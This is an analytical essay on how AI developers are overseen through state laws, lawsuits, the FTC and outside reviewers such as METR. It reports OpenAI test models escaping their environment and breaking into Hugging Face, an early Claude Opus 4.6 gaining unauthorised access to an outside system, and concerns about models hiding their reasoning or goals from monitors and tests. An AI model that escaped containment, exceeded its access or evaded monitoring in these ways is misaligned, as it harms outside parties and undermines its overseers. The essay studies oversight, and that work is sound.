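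SB 53 also created a channel for reporting "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can report incidents too, but the office is required to review only those reports that come from developers. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

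The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. An AI system that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not count, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The protections for staff may help outsiders more. The Act bars developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the Act. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Because employees can see the tests that a company leaves out of its system card, they are probably the attorney general's best source of evidence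 that the company broke its framework.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court applying that rule could have asked whether the model was safe enough, whatever the developer had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

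| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Basic duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Time to report most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
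| Oversight | Emergency services office receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Staff protections | Specific to AI risks | None of its own |

The original New York bill had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The new office may matter more than the fines. It will assess large developers and publish a report every year, and it can write rules. New York's administrative procedure law normally lets the public comment on proposed rules, so critics there could gain a formal way to request more specific frameworks. California's law has no equivalent.

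### The missing risk tiers at OpenAI

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, including with its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The allegation was an early public test of the law.

The allegation is based on a promise in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May and uses to comply with SB 53. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require particular safeguards. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

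OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices align with regulatory requirements.

That answer is stronger for cyberattacks than for loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the older framework's highest level, so it can argue that it did the assessment and only used a different label. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, OpenAI cannot have met that part of its promise by using the older framework alone. It may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them. SB 53's requirement to summarise assessments made under the framework would then matter.

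Like the critics of the frost bacteria and the Boston laboratory, the Midas Project pointed to an omission that a layperson could check, so it did not have to show that Astra was dangerous. It could do this because OpenAI had promised four tiers for every model. If OpenAI had promised only to "assess loss-of-control risks as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had little to point to.

The possible penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court treated all 12 omissions (four missing tiers in each of three releases) as separate violations and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $12 million. That is 2.4 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin to apply, and leading developers earn far more. OpenAI could probably also avoid the same complaint about future models by publishing tiers or by amending its framework to drop them.

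The Midas Project cannot itself sue over the matter under SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI over a separate incident and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

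### California's suit against OpenAI

The separate incident took place in July, when experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed it on July 21. Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its title, not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that the models had escaped, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies. The second is public nuisance law, which covers conditions that endanger a community. Here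 the state argues that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger to anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

The older laws offer the state more than SB 53 does. A judge can order a company to change how it operates, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may find many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted individual communications as violations.

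The deception claim is probably easier to prove. A court can compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with its records, without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The nuisance claim requires more proof, and OpenAI could argue that it has fixed the problem or that a risk of future attacks is too uncertain to count as a nuisance. In response, the state alleges that similar incidents continued and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

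OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a way to identify when its AI agents depart from instructions. He added that the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

The attorney general can demand documents before suing, which is a large advantage over other critics. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case continues, a judge could order OpenAI to hand over more, and some of it could become public at trial.

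### Four nonprofits against five developers

Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits filed a much broader case in the same court. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law and asked for an injunction.

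Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' own words. It quotes their chief executives' warnings that AI could end in disaster, and a statement in Anthropic's prospectus about how much harm a catastrophic incident could cause. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know there is no reliable way to control their systems but keep building more powerful ones. They also say the systems are already breaking the law without human direction.

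Using public warnings this way could discourage candor. If a candid risk report becomes evidence against the company that wrote it, the company's lawyers will want the next one to be vaguer. SB 53 limits this for large developers by banning misleading statements, but a vague statement may not be misleading.

The nonprofits' most immediate obstacle is standing. The attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having suffered any harm, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, a requirement California voters added in 2004. Even a well-founded fear of future catastrophe does not meet that requirement.

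An organisation can still qualify to sue by showing that it diverted staff time. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' group to sue a health insurer because the group had moved staff from other work to counter a policy that threatened its mission. Time spent only on preparing the lawsuit would not have counted. The nonprofits would have a plausible argument if they could show they moved staff from other work to respond to the companies' AI systems. They would have to show this for each of the five developers, and a group that already campaigned on AI may find it hard to prove that it diverted anything.

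Suing in state court helps the plaintiffs. In the mifepristone case, the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot create standing in federal court by spending money to oppose a policy, but California's courts set their own rules on standing.

If the plaintiffs succeed on this point, they will need a remedy that a judge can manage. California courts sometimes decline to decide unfair competition cases that would require them to make complex economic policy. A court might well decline to order a stop to advanced AI development, since the judge would have to define which systems were too advanced and then supervise five companies. The state's case is narrower, because a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its tests as it had told the public it did.

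The plaintiffs might try to use SB 53 as well. The Unfair Competition Law often lets people sue over a business's violation of another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the statute does not expressly bar others from seeking an injunction against a company that breaks its framework. If courts allowed such suits, a group that had lost money because of the breach could ask a judge to enforce the developer's promises. Developers would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general, and they might win. Both November cases are at their earliest stage, and neither has settled the question.

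### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. It has long treated companies that break their published privacy promises as deceptive, and the same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that breaks its published safety framework.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic had warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

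The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It more often obtains an order that binds the company for up to 20 years and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. An order requiring a developer to follow its safety framework would be harder to escape than SB 53, because the developer could not amend the order on its own.

Outsiders have little control over FTC enforcement. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, but the agency does not have to act on it or give reasons. It normally keeps investigations confidential until it sues or settles. When it proposes a settlement, it usually takes public comments for 30 days, so critics can object to the terms only after the agency and the company have agreed on them.

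## Outside review by invitation: what reviewers of AI safety arguments have changed

The FTC and California's attorney general can demand a developer's documents once they open an investigation. An invited reviewer can see confidential evidence without a subpoena, but the developer chooses the reviewer and sets the terms. Anthropic has invited METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to review its risk reports several times since 2025. METR's questions have led Anthropic to correct factual errors and change arguments in those reports. METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk every time.

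### How a review runs

The developer sends a small outside team the full report and marks the passages it plans to keep out of the public version. The reviewers ask questions, and the developer may correct the report while answering. The reviewers then write up their remaining disagreements and publish them after the developer has checked the text for secrets.

None of METR's reviews of these reports delayed a release. Anthropic was already using the models, at least internally, by the time METR gave its verdict. A critical review could change what Anthropic wrote about a model or how it handled the next one, but it came too late to affect the original decision.

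### The pilot review and a corrected answer about training

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its safety framework. It published the report on October 28, 2025, with a review by its own staff and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

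METR had started work ten weeks earlier. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the draft internal review and sample data from earlier tests, and let it talk to Apollo Research, another group that had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing them down, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

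This is unusually clear evidence of influence, because METR asked a specific question and both the answer and the text changed as a result. Anyone could have asked Anthropic the same question, but the company would have had no reason to reply. Its answers to the list are still confidential.

METR had less success in checking whether those answers were true. It planned to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but completed only one interview before publication. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

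An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The drop is only a rough measure of what METR achieved, because some of the problems in the final version were new, and Anthropic had also fixed others that METR raised in conversation but never put in a draft.

The main remaining disagreement was about what the tests could detect. METR thought Opus 4 might behave badly by something like instinct, without reasoning about it in words. Tests that rely on reading its reasoning would then miss the problem. METR still considered this unlikely in such a limited model and agreed that the risk was low. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic read the review before publication but made no changes to it.

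### Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared its report with METR on February 11 and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic had revised its report by March 3.

METR dropped two significant and six minor objections as a result. The first significant objection was that Anthropic had not clearly stated what a model would need to be able to do to commit sabotage, ideally in a form that a test could disprove. The second was that Anthropic had treated one stage of training as the main source of dangerous goals, although the other stages might also produce them.

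METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended reading the review of the original, because it recorded what METR thought of the report as first received. Publishing both helps anyone trying to measure a reviewer's influence. Otherwise, the public would have seen only the improved report and the milder review, and METR would have seemed to have found less wrong.

One objection that remained concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff. The company judged that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools, mainly because none of the 16 employees surveyed thought it could. But METR pointed out that three of them had originally said such a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them to do so.

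The survey would have been weak evidence even without that problem. If Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said no from the start, as many as 17 percent of its staff could still have believed the opposite (at 95 percent confidence, since 0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). The survey also measured employees' beliefs about the model, not its capabilities.

Private answers from Anthropic led METR to soften or drop several objections. Anthropic also disclosed that one test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had been flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but also slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other tests.

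METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the tests. It also said it was more confident overall because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

That reassurance turned out to be weaker than it seemed. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. Anthropic did not find out until August, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). METR's statement was accurate, because the incident happened in testing and not in public use, but how much a lack of known incidents reassures depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for them.

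The need to give METR complete evidence also made Anthropic check its own work, which helped it discover the January incident. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three similar incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which included the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

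Anthropic had the right to block the entire March review because it and METR were still piloting the process. It used its powers only to have METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about how the model's training had changed. METR said it wanted future agreements to let the company redact secrets but not block a review.

### May 2026: inadequate evidence for a conclusion METR accepted

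In May, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

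The evidence again included a staff survey. METR considered it weak evidence about the overall level of risk because it had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were badly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This made little difference given the survey's other weaknesses, but it shows why someone outside the company should check its summaries against the original responses.

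METR's objection to the argument itself was more serious. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research. METR replied that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before that point, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe.

Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of those fields.

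METR judged separately whether the model was safe and whether Anthropic had shown that it was. A US court reviewing an agency's decision looks mainly at the agency's own reasoning, as in *State Farm*, and can send the decision back. METR had no such power, and it let later evidence support a conclusion that the original report had not justified.

METR's approach is more sensible for a reader who only wants to know whether to worry about Opus 4.6, but it works less well as a check on the developer. The reassuring evidence existed partly because the model had been in use for months, so it could not have supported a decision to release the model. Anthropic and its critics could also each quote the result selectively, because METR agreed with Anthropic but found the company's evidence inadequate.

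The review led to some changes. METR wrote an updated version of it to cover revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and again told readers to rely on the original. METR also recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other evidence that might give earlier warning of progress.

### An uninvited review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers do not always need an invitation. Six people spent about four months of combined work reviewing Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and described the experience in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They had little contact with the company, so they mostly had to rely on the published argument.

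Their objections concerned the argument's premises and scope. Outsiders are well placed to make such objections, since they can examine an argument's structure without seeing confidential data. For example, if a model could do severe harm with less stealth or awareness of its situation than the case assumes, poor scores on tests of those abilities would not show that it was safe. The case also deals only with a model that hides its aims, so even a perfect version would not cover people who deliberately misuse the model.

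The main weakness of an uninvited review is that the reviewers cannot verify the facts. METR learned about the training pressure on Opus 4 by asking a question that Anthropic had agreed to answer. Reviewers working from a published document would have had to accept the company's description or note that they could not check it. They also cannot tell whether an apparent gap is a real flaw or something the developer addressed in an unpublished document. In its March review of Anthropic, METR withdrew several objections after seeing such information.

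On the other hand, Google DeepMind did not choose these reviewers, and their text contained no confidential information for it to protect. Readers can also follow every step of the review because they have the same document as the reviewers, which is rarely possible with an invited review.

### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who has nearly the same access inside a developer as the developer's own staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators in September 2026, and on October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work. The company said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

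According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment and space in its offices. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But it can no longer veto what they publish, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). These terms differ considerably from those of the March review:

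| | March 2026 review | Embedded METR team |
|---|---|---|
| How METR worked | Through a shared chat channel and comments on the report | In Anthropic's offices, on its equipment |
| What METR could see | The full report, an internal review and answers to its questions | Internal tools and data, much as an employee could |
| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic require redactions? | Yes | Yes |
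| Could METR disclose that it had redacted something? | Yes | Yes, and whether its findings depended on it |

Embedded evaluators could also solve the timing problem, because they can watch a model during training and follow the decisions about its release, whereas METR's earlier reviews started from a finished report. They still have no power to delay a release, so an early warning would help only if Anthropic's managers acted on it or if METR could publish in time.

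Besides METR, Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

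Access alone is also not enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models.

### October 2026: agreement that rests on limited abilities

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had agreed to this review before the new terms existed, so Anthropic could still veto it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

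METR's verdict was noticeably less reassuring than in 2025. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because of what the models could not yet do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

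Agreement of this kind will not last as models improve. In 2025 METR had already discounted its worry about hidden misbehaviour because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited. A year later, limited capability was still the main reason for reassurance, although Anthropic's models had become far more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues were in effect warning that the same argument might soon fail, although their conclusion alone reads as another agreement.

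### November 2026: a crossed threshold and missing evidence

On November 5, METR's embedded team produced its first results, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews. That is roughly six months of one person's time, not vastly more than the four months spent on the uninvited review of Google DeepMind. The two projects differed most in what the reviewers could see.

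METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This may be because earlier figures understated Anthropic's progress, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

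In a separate review published the same day, METR applied these findings to Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In the public version of the report, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold, the level that matters for that threshold.

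Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

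The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so Anthropic's statement could be literally true and still mislead the public. A critic with only the public report could have complained that the wording was vague, but METR could show that the company's own figures were almost exactly at the threshold. This is probably the best example so far of what confidential access adds to a review.

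But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its top-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

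Anthropic's earlier redactions, in the 2025 pilot, had been much smaller, and METR judged that they struck a reasonable balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who publishes as thezvi, complained that the November redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR reported finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can dispute METR's reading of the test scores, which are public, but not this more alarming finding, because the analysis behind it was redacted. Mowshowitz still praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, preferred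 a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

It is unclear whether METR's finding changed Anthropic's position. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The announcement relied partly on the company's overall rate of progress, which METR had also measured. METR's work may have prompted the announcement, or Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion from the same data.

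### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no. The essay was a response to Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges had several objections:

- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.
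- METR has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models. Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal.
- METR grew out of a group that received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit AI work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but cannot prove it.
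- Anthropic can send METR away whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 pilot report that METR reviewed.

METR responds to concerns like these with a policy of trying to reduce conflicts of interest and disclosing any that remain. It is funded by donations. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict into account but does not remove it, and auditors in most other industries would have to meet a stricter standard.

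None of Gyges's points shows that METR got anything wrong. METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including the miscounted survey answer and the doubts about its monitoring, but it has not yet rejected a headline conclusion about catastrophic risk. That record is consistent with Anthropic's conclusions being right, but also with METR being willing to criticise details and reluctant to oppose the company on the main point. A rejection would be much more informative, especially if Anthropic then continued to give METR access.

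The objection about dismissal is the hardest to answer. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the new terms, and removing the company's veto was a real improvement. But Anthropic still grants access voluntarily, and METR's future work depends on that access. Even an honest team that wants to be invited back may give the company the benefit of the doubt on a close question. Using several evaluators would help a little, because Anthropic would find it awkward to dismiss one whose findings the others shared, but a legal right of access would help more.

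### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has argued that outsiders should not have to trust the group's judgement. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she wrote that companies' claims about losing control of AI are usually too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to act more like scientists by looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

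Cotra expects this to help in three ways. Companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies could join the debate, and they have more reason to favour caution because they gain less from fast progress. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

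That last benefit would answer much of Gyges's criticism, because an evaluator's friendships matter less if readers can see the evidence. Cotra's example is METR's August 2026 investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but she thought a careful reader of its report could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

The November report did not meet this standard, as METR acknowledged. Readers most need to see evidence when experts could reasonably disagree about it, and METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR also said that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it.

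Anthropic has a legitimate reason for secrecy. Details of how a company speeds up AI research could help its competitors do the same, and many of the people who want more openness also want AI development to slow down. For material like this, a second team could review the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish its own conclusion. Opponents of the Long Mott reactors got access to sensitive parts of the application under a protective order, which is a precedent for showing such documents to critics as well as invited experts. If two teams with different backgrounds agreed, the public would have more reason to believe them, although it still could not check their reasoning.

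### Audit levels and reports from any researcher

Reviews vary so much in depth that "an outside group agreed" means little by itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI assurance levels" to show how deep a review went. These range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's 2025 pilot was far below the highest level, since METR said a developer could have gamed it.

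Levels like these would make it harder for a company to present a brief review as a thorough one. They could also show whether oversight was keeping up with the models. The 2025 pilot had involved interviews and written evidence, while METR's October review dealt with more capable models but relied on a single document. A label would have made that step down obvious. But the levels describe how strongly a review supports its conclusion, and do not oblige the developer to act on an unfavourable one.

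All of these arrangements depend on the developer inviting reviewers. Most researchers will never be invited, and some may find a dangerous flaw just by using a public model. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), propose a way for them to report such flaws, modelled on how software companies handle reports of security bugs. Researchers would fill in a standard report. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A shared system would pass reports to other companies whose models might have the same flaw.

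This would let a wider range of people object and give them protection they often lack. Terms of service can prohibit the kind of testing that reveals a flaw, so a researcher may risk losing an account or being sued. A standard report would also create a dated record of what a developer knew, which a regulator or court could later use.

The proposal is limited because outside researchers can only report what they can observe. They could show that a model's safeguards fail, but they could not have discovered that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer or that its private estimate was close to two. They also cannot test models that a company uses only internally.

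Embedded evaluators could make up for some of this. If a researcher reported a worrying behaviour, the evaluators could search the company's transcripts for earlier cases and check whether the developer had considered the behaviour when judging the risk. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts only when they had to prepare them for somebody else, which suggests that such a search can be worthwhile.

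## Government powers over model releases and the openings they leave to outsiders

An embedded evaluator can criticise a release and an independent researcher can report a flaw, but the company decides how to respond. Governments can now stop a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using a law that exempts such decisions from public comment and most court review. The European Union's AI Office gained the power to restrict models in August 2026, and EU law gives outsiders a few ways to prompt the office to act.

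### The June order and the ban on Claude Fable 5

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The legal site Just Security noted that the order invoked no statute that could support such a requirement, and expected the courts to block any attempt to impose one without statutory authority.

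Ten days later the government used a different statute when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had opened to the public on June 9. The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using the model. Americans lost access too, probably because a company cannot easily sort the users of a public service by nationality. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw two models and restored them on July 1.

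OpenAI was next, confirming on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the supposedly voluntary programme was a system of involuntary preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's policy as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

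Outsiders do not know what the government tests for or what result would make it hold up a model's release. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Because the rules are secret, a critic cannot accuse the government of breaking them the way the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its published framework.

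Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the government's motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* voiced the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for a long dispute over military use of its models, rather than acting out of serious worry about Fable 5. A published finding would have let readers test that suspicion.

Anyone can request the testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. The refusal itself counts as the injury, so standing is less of an obstacle than usual. But the Act exempts classified information, trade secrets and many internal deliberations, and it does not cover the president's closest advisers. A successful request would reveal only the procedure and would not give the requester a right to object to a model release.

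### How far export controls escape comment and review

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, or to share technology with foreigners inside the United States. Section 1762 exempts most of the department's actions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, agency hearings and court review.

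The department can therefore impose or lift a control without publishing a proposal, taking comments or answering them. Courts also will not review whether its explanation was adequate, so challengers cannot use the arguments that won *State Farm* and *Ohio v. EPA*. The 2018 Act also keeps licence applications and related information confidential unless the commerce secretary decides releasing them is in the national interest.

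Despite the exemption, courts can still hear constitutional claims and can step in if the department plainly exceeds its powers. That second route is very narrow. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions the department imposed over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit held that the company could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and would need to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit on its authority. The company was denied an injunction.

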